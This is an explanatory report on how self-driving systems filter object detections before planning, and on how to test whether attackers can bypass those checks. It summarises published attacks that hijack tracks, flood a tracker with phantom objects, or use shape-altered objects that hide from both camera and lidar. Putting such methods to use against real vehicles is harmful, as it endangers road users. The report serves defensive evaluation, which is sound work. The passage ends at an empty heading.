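# Checks between object detection and planning in self-driving systems, and how to test whether they can be bypassed

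## What the planner receives from perception, and what the checks guard against

A self-driving system turns measurements from its cameras, lidar and radar into a list of the objects around the vehicle, which it updates several times a second. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, uses this object list together with a map and the vehicle's own position and motion. The entries come mostly from object detectors, usually neural networks that find cars, cyclists, pedestrians and other objects in the sensor data. Detectors sometimes miss objects or report ones that don't exist, either by accident or because someone deliberately caused the error. Developers therefore place checks (or safeguards) between the detector and the planner to compare, filter, correct or veto detections before the vehicle acts on them.

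### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. The *Perception component reference implementation design* describes what happens next in version 2.0.0 of Autoware, an open-source driving system.

The lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and each sweep produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points, some of which lie on the pedestrian. The default detector searches a square that extends 76.8 metres from the vehicle on every side, and it outputs a box with a class and a score. A simpler method runs alongside it, grouping neighbouring points that do not belong to the ground into clusters and passing these on as objects. So far the system has used a single frame, which does not show whether the pedestrian is standing or walking. According to the *Object* message definition in the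 Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework common in robotics, software can rely on an object's position and shape after one frame, but on its velocity and acceleration only after matching the object over several.

The tracker does that matching. It accepts up to twelve streams of detections. For each batch, it estimates the current positions of its existing tracks, pairs them with the new detections, updates the matched tracks, drops old tracks and starts new ones. The pedestrian now has an identifier and a velocity. The tracker publishes its results ten times a second, even when one detector's output has not arrived. Prediction then uses the map's lanes to project where each tracked object may go.

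The result is the pedestrian's entry in the object list. The fields below come from the message that Autoware's *Perception* specifies, and the values are invented for this example.

| Field | Value for the pedestrian | Stage that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 217 | Tracking |
| Existence probability | 0.88 | Detection, then tracking |
| Class, with probability | Pedestrian, 0.91 | Detection, then tracking |
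| Position and heading, with uncertainty | 30 m ahead, 3 m to the right, facing the road | Detection, then tracking |
| Velocity and acceleration, with uncertainty | 1.4 m/s towards the lane, steady | Tracking |
| Shape and dimensions | Cylinder, 0.6 m wide, 1.7 m high | Detection, then tracking |
| Predicted paths, each with a confidence | Enters the car's path in about 2 s, 0.8 | Prediction |

An object's confidence is thus at least two numbers, one for whether anything is there and one for what it is. Both matter to the planner. One of the twelve class labels in ROS's *ObjectClassification* is for things that a vehicle can safely drive over, such as a leaf, and giving a real obstacle that label may be almost as bad as failing to detect it.

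At 13.9 metres per second, the car would reach the pedestrian in a little over two seconds, just as the pedestrian enters its path. The planner must produce a new trajectory, which Autoware's *Planning* defines as a sequence of points with a speed and an acceleration at each. Hard braking at 6 metres per second squared stops the car in about 16 metres. That leaves 14 metres, or one second, for everything that must happen before braking starts. The tracker produces ten outputs in that second, and any check that waits for more frames before accepting the pedestrian uses part of it.

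Besides the object list, the planner receives the lidar points left after the ground is removed, and a grid map that marks blind spots. Autoware's *Perception component design* calls these obstacle points "more primitive than detected objects". They have no class, velocity or predicted path. If every detector missed a pedestrian, the planner could still receive the points from that pedestrian and the car might stop for them, but it could not anticipate where the pedestrian was heading. The same document lists "error-free recognition" as a non-goal of the perception component, so the planner has to cope with an object list that is sometimes wrong.

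### Phantom and missed objects

A list of detected objects can include a phantom object that doesn't exist (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, traces both kinds of error through the whole driving system. Phantoms typically lead to braking, and missed objects to a collision. An error has these effects only if it survives the combination with other sensors and concerns something close enough to the vehicle's path to change the plan.

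If the detector misses an object, the planner has no reason to brake for it. A late detection has a similar but smaller effect because it delays braking. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, Waymo said that the car had detected the child and slowed from roughly 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child suffered minor injuries. On Waymo's figures, the car lost more than 85 per cent of its kinetic energy before the impact, and it would have lost none if the detector had missed the child.

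Braking for phantom objects can also injure people. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) lists sudden jerks and rear-end collisions as consequences. Test drivers' injury reports, obtained by the news site TechCrunch and summarised in BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, provide some evidence of the jerks. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025, largely from aggressive braking, and one driver could not work for more than 150 days. Drivers for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described abrupt stops, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. Phantoms are only a possible cause of the Waymo injuries, since nobody has published the software's output from the time. The US road safety regulator also spent four years investigating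 Tesla over phantom braking, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

Let *p* be the probability that a detected object is real, *H* the harm from hitting it and *B* the harm from braking for nothing. Braking does less expected harm when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *B*, that is, when *p* exceeds *B* / (*B* + *H*). If hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake for any possible pedestrian with more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. But detectors produce many low-confidence detections, and a car that stopped for all of them would be undriveable. *B* also rises steeply when a lorry is following close behind.

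### What a check can do, and what it can compare

Checks differ in what they can do, and the difference matters a great deal. A check can delete an object from the list, restore one that has dropped out, correct an entry (its class or position, for instance), or leave the list alone and raise an alarm.

Vivekanandan and colleagues built a check that only removes detections. Their base detector proposes 3D boxes for cars from camera images alone. The check scores each box on whether the lidar points inside it fit the shape of a car, whether its outline matches what a separate image-segmentation network marks as a car, whether it stands on the ground, and whether it is parallel to the ground. Each of the four scores is zero for perfect agreement and grows with disagreement, and the check rejects boxes that disagree too much. Autoware offers a much simpler check of the same type, an optional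 validator that removes objects with no obstacle points.

A check of this type cannot recover an object the detector missed, because its output is always a subset of the detector's output. It can reduce the number of phantoms, but it adds a miss each time it rejects a real object. An attacker can therefore also cause a miss without interfering with the detector, by making the check reject a real object as implausible.

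Restoring a missing object requires information from outside the current detections. Autoware's tracker supplies some by maintaining an object's track when the detector briefly loses it. This helps with a pedestrian the system has already tracked, but not with one who emerges from behind a parked van and whom the detector misses from the first frame, because there is no track to continue. Another sensor or detector has to add that pedestrian to the object list.

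Finally, an alarm does not change what the vehicle does unless the system is also designed to respond to it. In *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in self-driving systems, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that six of the nine defences they examined used consistency checks, and that all six were designed to detect attacks.

Shen and colleagues describe consistency checking as a comparison with other, ideally independent, measurements or with properties of the data that ought not to vary. In practice a check can compare a detection with:

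- another sensor, as when lidar points have to confirm a box from the camera;
- physics, since a solid object blocks the laser and leaves a shadow in the point cloud;
- past frames, because real objects do not usually appear from nowhere or jump sideways;
- the scene, in which some objects belong in some places and not in others;
- a second detector that works on the same data by a different method.

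Each comparison depends on an assumption, such as that the camera and lidar will not fail together or that the object was visible a moment ago. An attacker tries to bypass the check by making its assumption false.

### The attacker

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, access and knowledge, and a claim that a check "stops attacks" means little unless all three are specified.

The attack goals that Shen and colleagues found correspond fairly directly to the two kinds of error. An attacker who wants a crash will usually try to make the system miss a vehicle or a person, and one who wants the car to break a traffic rule may hide a stop sign. An attacker who wants to strand the car and block the road behind it can create a phantom obstacle, which can also be dangerous if it triggers hard braking.

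An attacker can reach the system in three ways. The least intrusive is through an object in the scene with an altered surface, an unusual shape or a carefully chosen position. The attacker can also spoof a sensor by sending it a signal that makes it detect something that is not there or miss something that is. Finally, an attacker who has compromised the sensor or the software behind it can alter the data directly. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 63.0 per cent of the attacks used the physical scene, 27.8 per cent used a signal at the sensor and 11.1 per cent used access to the system's internals (a few used more than one). The type of access affects which comparisons are still useful. Comparing a lidar with a second sensor is a good way to detect lidar spoofing, but it is less useful against a strange object in the road, because the object is in front of both the camera and the lidar.

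Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's design and the sensor parameters. A grey-box attacker lacks some of this knowledge, typically the model's internal weights, though some grey-box attacks still need the model's confidence scores. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and may develop the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the real one. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed were white-box. Zhang and colleagues observe that black-box versions are usually weaker, and that some white-box assumptions are hard to believe, such as an attacker having the victim's own lidar data. White-box results are best read as an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

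Many published attacks are designed with knowledge of the detector but without regard to the check, so when a check defeats them, it is largely because they were not built to evade it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the check and targets both the check and the detector. Only three of the eight defence papers in the survey by Shen and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in any form. All three reported that the defence held, but the people who designed each defence also ran the attacks on it.

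### Two rates, and why accidents and attacks need different tests

The bypass rate is the share of all attack attempts that fool the detector and get past the check. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts, 120 of them fool the detector, and the check stops 90 of those. The remaining 30 get through, so the bypass rate is 15 per cent. This rate is the product of two factors: the share of attempts that fool the detector (60 per cent) and the share of those that the check lets pass (25 per cent). Test results should include both factors, because the bypass rate can be low even when the check stops nothing. If only ten of the 200 attempts had fooled the detector, the bypass rate would have been 5 per cent with the check switched off.

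The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the check wrongly flags. It is meaningless without a unit, which may be the object, the frame, the track or the hour. At ten frames a second, for example, one false alarm in 10,000 frames is 3.6 an hour. The bypass rate should be reported with the false alarm rate, because a check that flags everything has a bypass rate of zero.

Engineers can test for random faults by collecting driving data that resembles the conditions of use and counting the errors. If 3,000 independent cases produce no failure, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This bound holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, so it does not apply when an attacker chooses the cases.

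Tracking corrects random misses much better than sustained ones. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, at random and independently, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion, and a tracker that bridges short gaps all but removes the problem. Real misses are not fully independent, because rain or an odd posture persists from frame to frame, but an attacker can deliberately try to cause a miss in every frame. One of Zhang and colleagues' main findings is that fusion and tracking correct transient faults, while sustained errors repeatedly force the same wrong decision. They add that errors are hard to sustain outside the laboratory. In one earlier experiment, keeping a prediction wrong for six frames was substantially harder than for one.

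An attacker can also try many disturbances in advance and then use the one that worked on the road. If one of 200 different disturbances gets past the checks, the average bypass rate is only 0.5 per cent. But if that disturbance worked for a lasting reason rather than by luck, it will probably work again on the next car that runs the same software. The reason could be a gap in the detector's training data or a false assumption in the check. The average over all attempts doesn't show whether a disturbance works repeatedly, so a test against attackers has to repeat the most successful one.

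## Score thresholds, region filters and tracking

Every self-driving system discards some of what its detectors report. Engineers add these filters to remove nuisances such as reflections, raindrops and empty bounding boxes, rarely with an attacker in mind. A detection must clear a score threshold, and it may also have to lie in a relevant region, contain enough lidar points and recur over several frames. An attacker has to satisfy every rule that applies to create a phantom object, but can hide a real one by making its detection fail any single rule.

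### Score thresholds

A detector gives each box a score between 0 and 1, and the system drops boxes that score below a fixed threshold. In Autoware 2.0.0 the threshold is 0.35 for the default lidar detector, CenterPoint, and 0.2 for a camera-only detector, BEVDet. These thresholds are not directly comparable, because each network learns its own scores. A score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that, for example, about 35 per cent of boxes scoring 0.35 are real. Even then, a threshold of 0.35 would be far above the 1 per cent probability at which the earlier calculation favoured braking for a pedestrian. Such a high threshold is tolerable only if a pedestrian who scores below it in one frame scores above it a few frames later.

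An attacker can cause a miss by pushing an object's score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, a pedestrian in plain view who scores 0.80 has a margin of 0.45, but one half hidden by a parked car who scores 0.40 has a margin of only 0.05. A test that uses only clear, close objects will therefore make the system look harder to attack than it is. Lowering the threshold widens the margin but lets more phantoms through. To limit phantoms, Autoware's designers planned a high threshold for camera-only detections, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one, and its tracker can start new tracks from these detections.

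*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how some trackers, including ByteTrack, use two score thresholds. A detection above the upper threshold can start a track, while one between the two can only keep an existing track alive. The reasoning is that a low score often comes from a real object that is partly hidden or blurred. Using these weaker detections makes it harder to hide a pedestrian the system is already tracking, but it also lets an attacker keep a phantom object's track alive with detections too weak to have started it.

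### Filters by map and position

Autoware's *detected_object_validation* package, which is meant to remove obvious false positives, includes two region filters. One removes objects outside the lanes of the map. The other removes objects outside a rectangle that by default reaches 100 metres ahead of the vehicle and 10 metres to each side. By default, both filters apply only to objects of unknown class, not to cars, cyclists or pedestrians. The first filter can also remove objects heading more than 45 degrees away from the lane's direction, but that option is off by default.

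Exempting the known classes from the map filter is sensible, but a missed detection can then cause the filter to delete a real object. Suppose the neural network misses a pedestrian waiting on the pavement, and only the simpler clustering method picks up the lidar points. The cluster has no class, so the filter deletes it until the pedestrian steps into the lane, which is too late for the planner to anticipate the crossing.

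A map filter also depends on the vehicle's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is a metre off to one side, the filter's boundary is too, and the default safety margin around the lanes is zero. An attacker who can shift the position estimate could therefore make the filter remove unclassified objects at the lane edge.

Such filters often begin as quick fixes. Autoware.Auto's *off_map_obstacles_filter_nodes* describes the map filter in this older branch of Autoware as a "temporary workaround" for off-map obstacles, many of them spurious, that kept interrupting parking manoeuvres. The developers wrote that the true solution was better detection and a parking planner that could resume after an obstacle had gone.

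### Comparing a box with the lidar points inside it

The package also contains two validators that compare detections with lidar data. The first, described in Autoware's *obstacle pointcloud based validator*, counts the obstacle points in each detected box and deletes the object if there are too few. The required number can vary with distance, but the current defaults set both its minimum and maximum to ten, so the validator requires ten points at any distance up to 70 metres. It does not check objects farther away.

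The number of lidar points on an object falls with the square of its distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, a flat object 0.7 metres high and 0.3 metres wide returns about 43 points at 20 metres, 11 at 40 metres and 5 at 60 metres. The validator would therefore delete it beyond roughly 40 metres even if the detector had found it. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide would still return about 17 points at 70 metres. A user reported this kind of failure, with no attacker involved, on GitHub in *obstacle pointcloud based validator node Incorrectly removes the small DetectedObjects (traffic cone)*, which concerns an older release of Autoware. The detector found traffic cones only occasionally, and the validator removed the few it found.

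The second validator uses an occupancy grid, a map of the surroundings divided into cells. According to Autoware's *occupancy grid based validator*, it classifies each cell as free or non-free and, by default, deletes an object if less than 60 per cent of its area is non-free. This rule copes better with small objects but depends on the size of the box. If the detector draws an eight-metre box around a four-metre car on an otherwise empty road, about half the box is free space and the validator deletes a real car. Cells hidden from the lidar also count as non-free, so a phantom object behind a parked lorry would pass.

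Both validators catch mistakes by the neural network, such as a box drawn around nothing. They are much less useful against false sensor data, because the default detector and the validators use the same lidar. An attacker who spoofs enough points to make the detector report a car has probably also supplied the ten points needed to confirm it.

### How a track begins and ends

A tracker filters detections over time. Autoware and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, both track objects with a Kalman filter (Li and Velipasalar, 2020, *Weighted Average Precision*). The filter predicts each object's next position from its estimated velocity, then corrects the prediction with the new detection, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The tracker also needs rules for when to start, publish and drop a track.

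Autoware needs three measurements before it counts a pedestrian's track as confident, and by default it does not publish tentative tracks. With one detector at ten frames a second, the third measurement comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. Autoware drops a track after one second without a measurement, and the track's existence probability falls in the meantime. A code change from August 2025, listed by CodeScene, set that probability to halve every 0.5 seconds, so a pedestrian at 0.88 would fall to 0.44 after half a second and 0.22 after a full one.

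Apollo decides which tracks to publish after fusing the sensor data. A step called the gatekeeper passes tracks that the lidar currently detects, but sets further conditions for tracks that only the radar or the camera supports. An attacker who wants Apollo to publish a phantom object therefore has the most to gain from targeting the lidar.

Trackers can also decide whether to keep a track by using its detection history or a running score. In an example history rule from MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, the tracker deletes a track only after six frames in a row without a detection. A score rule adds up the evidence from each frame, taking account of how often the detector sees real objects and how often it reports false ones. If a detector normally sees a visible object in 90 per cent of frames, one miss cuts the odds that the object exists to about a tenth, and three misses cut them to about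 a thousandth. This calculation is correct when misses are random and independent. But if an attacker can cause three misses in a row, the tracker drops a real object sooner when the detector is normally better.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a tracker deletes a track after ten consecutive misses, which is equivalent to Autoware's one-second limit at ten frames a second. If an attack hides the object in each frame with probability *h*, independently of the other frames, the probability that it hides the object in all ten frames of a given run is *h*¹⁰. This is 35 per cent when *h* is 90 per cent, and 82 per cent when *h* is 98 per cent. The table also includes a tracker that waits for 60 misses and one that confirms a new object only after three detections within ten frames.

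| Share of frames in which the attack hides the object | Chance of hiding it in 10 given frames in a row | Chance of hiding it in 60 given frames in a row | Chance that a new object gets fewer than 3 detections in 10 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.1% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.2% | 93% |
| 95% | 60% | 5% | 99% |
| 98% | 82% | 30% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 55% | over 99.9% |

Tracking protects objects that the system is already tracking far better than it protects new ones. An attack that works in 90 per cent of frames has about a one in three chance of removing an existing track in a given second, but a 93 per cent chance of preventing a new track from forming. Many published results include only the share of frames in which the attack fooled the detector, and not whether the object already had a track when the attack began.

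The figure of 35 per cent also applies to only one particular run of ten frames, and the attacker has many such runs as a car approaches. The chance of ten consecutive misses somewhere in 20 frames is 70 per cent, and in 30 frames, or three seconds, it is 87 per cent.

All these figures assume independent frames, and real frames are not independent. At 50 km/h the car moves 1.4 metres between frames at ten frames a second. The detector then processes almost the same view of the same disturbance in the same light, and will usually produce almost the same result. An attack may work at every distance between 30 and 15 metres and fail at every distance beyond. An average therefore says little about the longest run of misses. Consider three attacks that each hide an object in 90 per cent of frames:

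- The first succeeds or fails independently in each frame, and produces ten misses in a given run of ten 35 per cent of the time.
- The second works perfectly on nine approaches out of ten and not at all on the other, so it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.
- The third fails in exactly every tenth frame and never deletes the track.

A test should record the longest run of misses on each approach as well as the average.

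### Hijacking a track

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, were the first to attack detection and tracking together. Their tracker, set as earlier work recommended for a camera at 30 frames a second, created a track after six consecutive detections and deleted it after 60 frames without a detection. They concluded that an attack aimed only at the detector would need a success rate above 98 per cent, and that no existing attack came close to that rate.

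Their 98 per cent is 59 frames out of 60, not the threshold at which such an attack starts to work. If frames were independent, an attack with that success rate would hide an object for 60 frames in a row only 36 per cent of the time. An attack with a much lower average rate could do so when frames are correlated, on the approaches where it works at all. Their broader point still holds, because two seconds of memory is a serious obstacle to an attack that only makes an object flicker.

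Their own attack exploits the tracker's assumptions that a detection near an object's predicted position belongs to that object and that any offset reflects real movement. The attack makes the detector report the object slightly away from its true position for a few frames, so the tracker gives the track a false velocity and the track drifts away. When the detections return to normal, they no longer match the track. The drifting track remains as a phantom object for up to two seconds, and the real object stays off the list of tracked objects until it has collected six new detections, which takes 0.2 seconds.

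Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 clips hand-picked from 100 random ones in a public collection of driving videos. They tried to make a parked car appear to pull into the road in ten clips and a car ahead appear to leave the road in the other ten. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while an earlier attack that only erased the object succeeded in at most 25 per cent of cases. A single frame was enough in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on how the tracker was tuned.

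They altered recorded images, so no car reacted to anything, and they counted an attack as successful if the real object no longer matched any existing track after the attack ended. They warn that a car could make an emergency stop for a phantom that stays in the lane for two seconds, which is believable. They also warn of a collision with a car that disappears for 0.2 seconds. This is less believable because the vehicle behind travels under three metres in that time at 50 km/h, although a repeated attack could make the car disappear for longer. The tracker also used only one camera, and a second sensor might have kept detecting the car in its true position.

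No setting of the tracker's memory both removes phantoms quickly and keeps track of real objects while they are hidden. Jia and colleagues also tried a tracker that deletes tracks after five frames without a detection. This cuts the time a hijacked phantom lasts from two seconds to a sixth of a second, but hiding a real object from the detector for five frames is then enough to delete its track.

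The result also affects alarms whose timing is based on the tracker's memory. Li and Velipasalar built an attack detector that compares the object detector's output on each image with its output on a simplified copy. To avoid needless alarms, they count only attacks that outlast the tracker's memory. With a memory of 60 frames, such an alarm would not report a hijack that lasted three frames.

### Traffic signs that stay in memory

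*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference, reports trials of physical attacks on commercial sign recognition systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than expected. One likely reason is that these systems store the signs they have recognised, so a speed limit sign stays in memory even if the detector loses it a moment later.

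Such a memory makes real signs harder to hide and fake signs easier to introduce. Suppose the camera gets 20 independent looks at a sign as the car approaches, and a single successful reading is enough to store it. An attack that hides a real sign in 90 per cent of looks keeps it out of memory only 12 per cent of the time. A fake sign that the detector accepts in only 10 per cent of looks gets into memory 88 per cent of the time. Scoring both attacks frame by frame would rank the hiding attack higher, even though the fake sign succeeds far more often.

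The low overall success rate is good evidence that attacks which work on a research model may well fail on a production car. It is weaker evidence that the cars are secure, because some attacks worked reliably and an attacker who knew about the memory would concentrate on false signs.

### Flooding the tracker

An attacker can also give the tracker more work than it can finish in time, rather than target individual tracks. The tracker compares its tracks with the new detections on every frame, so its work grows roughly with the number of tracks times the number of detections. An earlier attack, SlowTrack, alters images so that the detector reports many nonexistent objects, each of which starts or renews a track. Limiting detections per frame does not prevent this, because tracks accumulate across frames. With 500 detections per frame and a memory of 30 frames, the tracker could in principle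 hold about 15,000 tracks.

Gu and colleagues measured the effect in October 2026 on an embedded computer running pedestrian videos. The attack raised the average number of tracks from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds a frame. Their defence, TrackShield, checks for unusual counts, such as a sudden rise in the number of tracks or a fall in the share of detections that match a track. It first limits new tracks, then deletes young or weakly matched ones. A separate cap always limits how many tracks and detections enter each comparison. TrackShield cut the tracking time under attack to 6.27 milliseconds. It also cut the share of frames that took the whole perception process more than 50 milliseconds from 100 to 0.7 per cent.

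TrackShield delivered the object list on time but left it almost empty. In a separate accuracy test on the same footage, the attack without the defence produced 189,508 phantom boxes and made the tracker miss 8,263 of 12,075 real ones. TrackShield reduced the phantoms to fewer than 50 but raised the misses to 12,047. While its strongest response is active, it deletes every new track, real or not. Gu and colleagues present TrackShield as a defence of timing rather than accuracy, and argue that a prompt but degraded output gives fallback systems a chance to react. That works only if an alarm accompanies the list, because the planner otherwise cannot tell whether the defence removed the objects or the road is clear.

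In normal driving, the defence's default settings raise the number of misses only slightly, from 3,860 to 4,007. But when Gu and colleagues made the anomaly detector more sensitive, it responded on 99.8 per cent of normal frames and misses rose to 9,938. An attacker might therefore try to trigger the response deliberately so that the defence deletes real objects. Gu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, and the attack they used was white-box, with no limit on how much it could alter the images.

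Where the limit is applied also matters. Gu and colleagues tried a version of the defence on a tracker that compares objects by appearance as well as position. It reduced tracking time under attack only from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds a frame, because the appearance step processes all the detections before the limit applies.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Nobody had attacked the car. According to the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but two rules applied between detection and braking delayed the response for nearly all of that time.

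The first concerned tracking. The system classed Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between classes several more times before settling briefly on a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. After several of these changes it treated her as stationary, although she was walking steadily across the road. The class mattered because the software expected different kinds of object to move in different ways. Some checks against attackers use the same expectation.

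The second rule delayed any hard braking by one second. Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, and it relied on the human operator to step in if the danger was real. The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the immediate cause of the crash and also criticised Uber's safety management.

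The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the pause began and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It was about 22 metres from her when the system detected the danger. Immediate braking at 6 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 mph and the collision energy by about two thirds, though the car would still have hit her.

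## Combining camera, lidar and radar

Score thresholds, point counts and tracking mostly compare a detector's output with data from the same sensor, so false data from that sensor can pass all of them. Sensor fusion adds sensors that work on different principles. A camera records colour and fine detail, but a single image does not contain an object's distance. A lidar measures distance but gets only a few points from distant objects. A radar measures distance and relative speed and works well in rain and fog, but gives only a coarse outline of an object.

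Developers use fusion mainly because it makes detection more accurate, but many also rely on it for security. Relying on it this way assumes that at least one sensor will always give the right answer, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Whether the system uses that answer depends on how it combines the sensors' outputs.

### From raw data to finished tracks

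A system can combine raw data before detection, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel and running a single detector on the coloured points. It can also combine learned features. In that design, one neural network reduces the image to arrays of numbers, another does the same with the point cloud, and a third turns both sets of arrays into a single list of boxes.

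In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues tested two research detectors that combine camera and lidar features, AVOD and EPNet, as well as detectors that use the sensors one after the other. In Frustum PointNet, for instance, a camera detector draws a box on the image, and a lidar network then looks for one object in the region of space behind that box.

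In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and sometimes its own tracker, and the system matches and combines their outputs. Apollo and Autoware.AI, an older version of Autoware, did this with hand-written rules when Cao and colleagues studied them. Such rules are easier to debug than a neural network, and developers can replace one detector without rebuilding the rest.

| What the system combines | What a later check can compare |
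|---|---|
| Raw data | Only the joint result, unless the system also keeps each sensor's data |
| Learned features | Only the joint result, since the features do not stand for separate objects |
| Camera boxes that direct a lidar search | Whether the lidar found something behind each camera box, but nothing about objects the camera missed |
| Finished detections | Which sensors reported each object in the current frame |
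| Finished tracks | Which sensors reported each object, for how long, and at what position and speed |

Late fusion is therefore the easiest to check, but it discards weak evidence. Suppose a half-hidden pedestrian scores 0.30 with both the camera detector and the lidar detector. If each detector has a threshold of 0.35, both reject the pedestrian and late fusion never receives it. Yet the two scores together imply a 78 per cent chance that the pedestrian is there, assuming that the scores are true probabilities, the detectors' errors are independent and 5 per cent of all candidates are real. A system that combined the data earlier could use this evidence.

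### Either sensor, or both

Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 1 per cent of real objects and each report a phantom object in 1 per cent of frames, and that their errors are independent. If the system keeps every object that either sensor reports, it misses only 0.01 per cent of real objects (1 per cent of 1 per cent), but almost 2 per cent of frames contain a phantom. If it keeps only the objects that both sensors report, it misses almost 2 per cent of real objects, but fewer than 0.01 per cent of frames contain a phantom, because both sensors would have to report one in the same place in the same frame.

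Now suppose a common cause, such as dense fog, hides 0.5 per cent of all objects from both sensors. Each sensor still misses 1 per cent of objects, but half of its misses are now shared. A system that keeps whatever either sensor reports then misses just over 0.5 per cent of objects, fifty times as many as before. Better detectors would hardly help, because even with no independent errors the system would still miss 0.5 per cent.

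| Rule for keeping an object | Objects missed if errors are independent | Objects missed if a common cause hides 0.5% from camera and lidar | Frames with a phantom, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Camera or lidar reports it | 0.01% | 0.50% | 1.99% |
| Camera and lidar both report it | 1.99% | 1.50% | at most 0.01% |
| At least two of camera, lidar and radar report it | 0.03% | 0.51% | at most 0.03% |
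| Any of camera, lidar and radar reports it | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 2.97% |

The last two rows assume that the radar also misses 1 per cent of objects and reports a phantom in 1 per cent of frames, independently of the others. Under a majority vote, the radar does not prevent misses from the common cause, because the camera and lidar outvote it whenever they miss the same object. It helps only if the system accepts an object that the radar alone reports, and then phantoms appear in almost 3 per cent of frames. Apollo's gatekeeper sets further conditions for tracks that only the radar or the camera supports, to avoid such phantoms, but this causes some extra misses.

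Testing each sensor separately cannot reveal a common cause, because each sensor misses 1 per cent of objects whether or not there is one. A tester has to count the objects that both sensors miss. Among 10,000 real objects, both sensors would miss about one if their errors were independent and about 50 with the common cause. People have to label the 10,000 objects by hand, because the system's own records don't include objects that both detectors missed.

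### A printed object that camera and lidar both miss

Cao and colleagues looked for an object that an attacker could leave on the road to fool both camera and lidar. Stickers and paint can fool a camera but hardly affect a lidar, whereas an object's shape affects both. In a white-box attack, they therefore used an optimisation program to alter the shapes of ordinary objects slightly until neither detector found them.

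Cao and colleagues tested the attack on four pairings of a lidar detector with a camera detector, taken from Apollo and Autoware.AI. The objects were a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. They digitally inserted each object 7 metres ahead of the vehicle, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph, in 100 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of camera and lidar recordings. The detectors found the unaltered objects in every scene. They missed the altered cone and bench in all 100 scenes, and the altered toy car in 91 to 97, depending on the pairing.

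These figures include only cases where both detectors missed the object, so a system that keeps every object detected by either sensor would have missed it too. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone from both detectors in only 8 per cent of scenes. Data on ordinary damaged cones would therefore badly underestimate what a deliberate attack can do.

The physical tests were smaller. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a roof lidar around a full-size printed cube. An older Apollo lidar detector found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. They then lost access to the car, so they tested camera and lidar together on a model road at about one-seventh scale. The system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions and missed the altered one at 18 of 20. With so few positions, the attack's true success rate could be from about 68 to 99 per cent.

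Finally, they had Apollo 5.0 drive towards each cone in a simulator at 30 km/h. It stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100. Both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker received no detections of it. The runs repeated one scene on one road with small random differences, so they are good evidence that the failure is repeatable there but weak evidence about other roads.

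An attacker may not need full knowledge of the system. Altered objects designed for one pairing of detectors also worked on the others about 75 per cent of the time, although some of the pairings shared a detector. Among the defences Cao and colleagues tried, smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success rate to 66 per cent, and retraining one of the camera detectors on altered objects cut it to 69 per cent. Neither defence made the system miss ordinary objects. They did not test either one against an adaptive attack, so even these modest gains may be overstated.

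Cao and colleagues did not test learned fusion or radar. They suggested that adding radar would make the attack harder but not impossible, because an object's shape also affects its radar echo. A separate radar-based emergency brake might still prevent the crash. They doubted this, citing a 2019 report in which such brakes failed to avoid 60 per cent of crashes, but that figure is now seven years old.

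### Attacking one sensor

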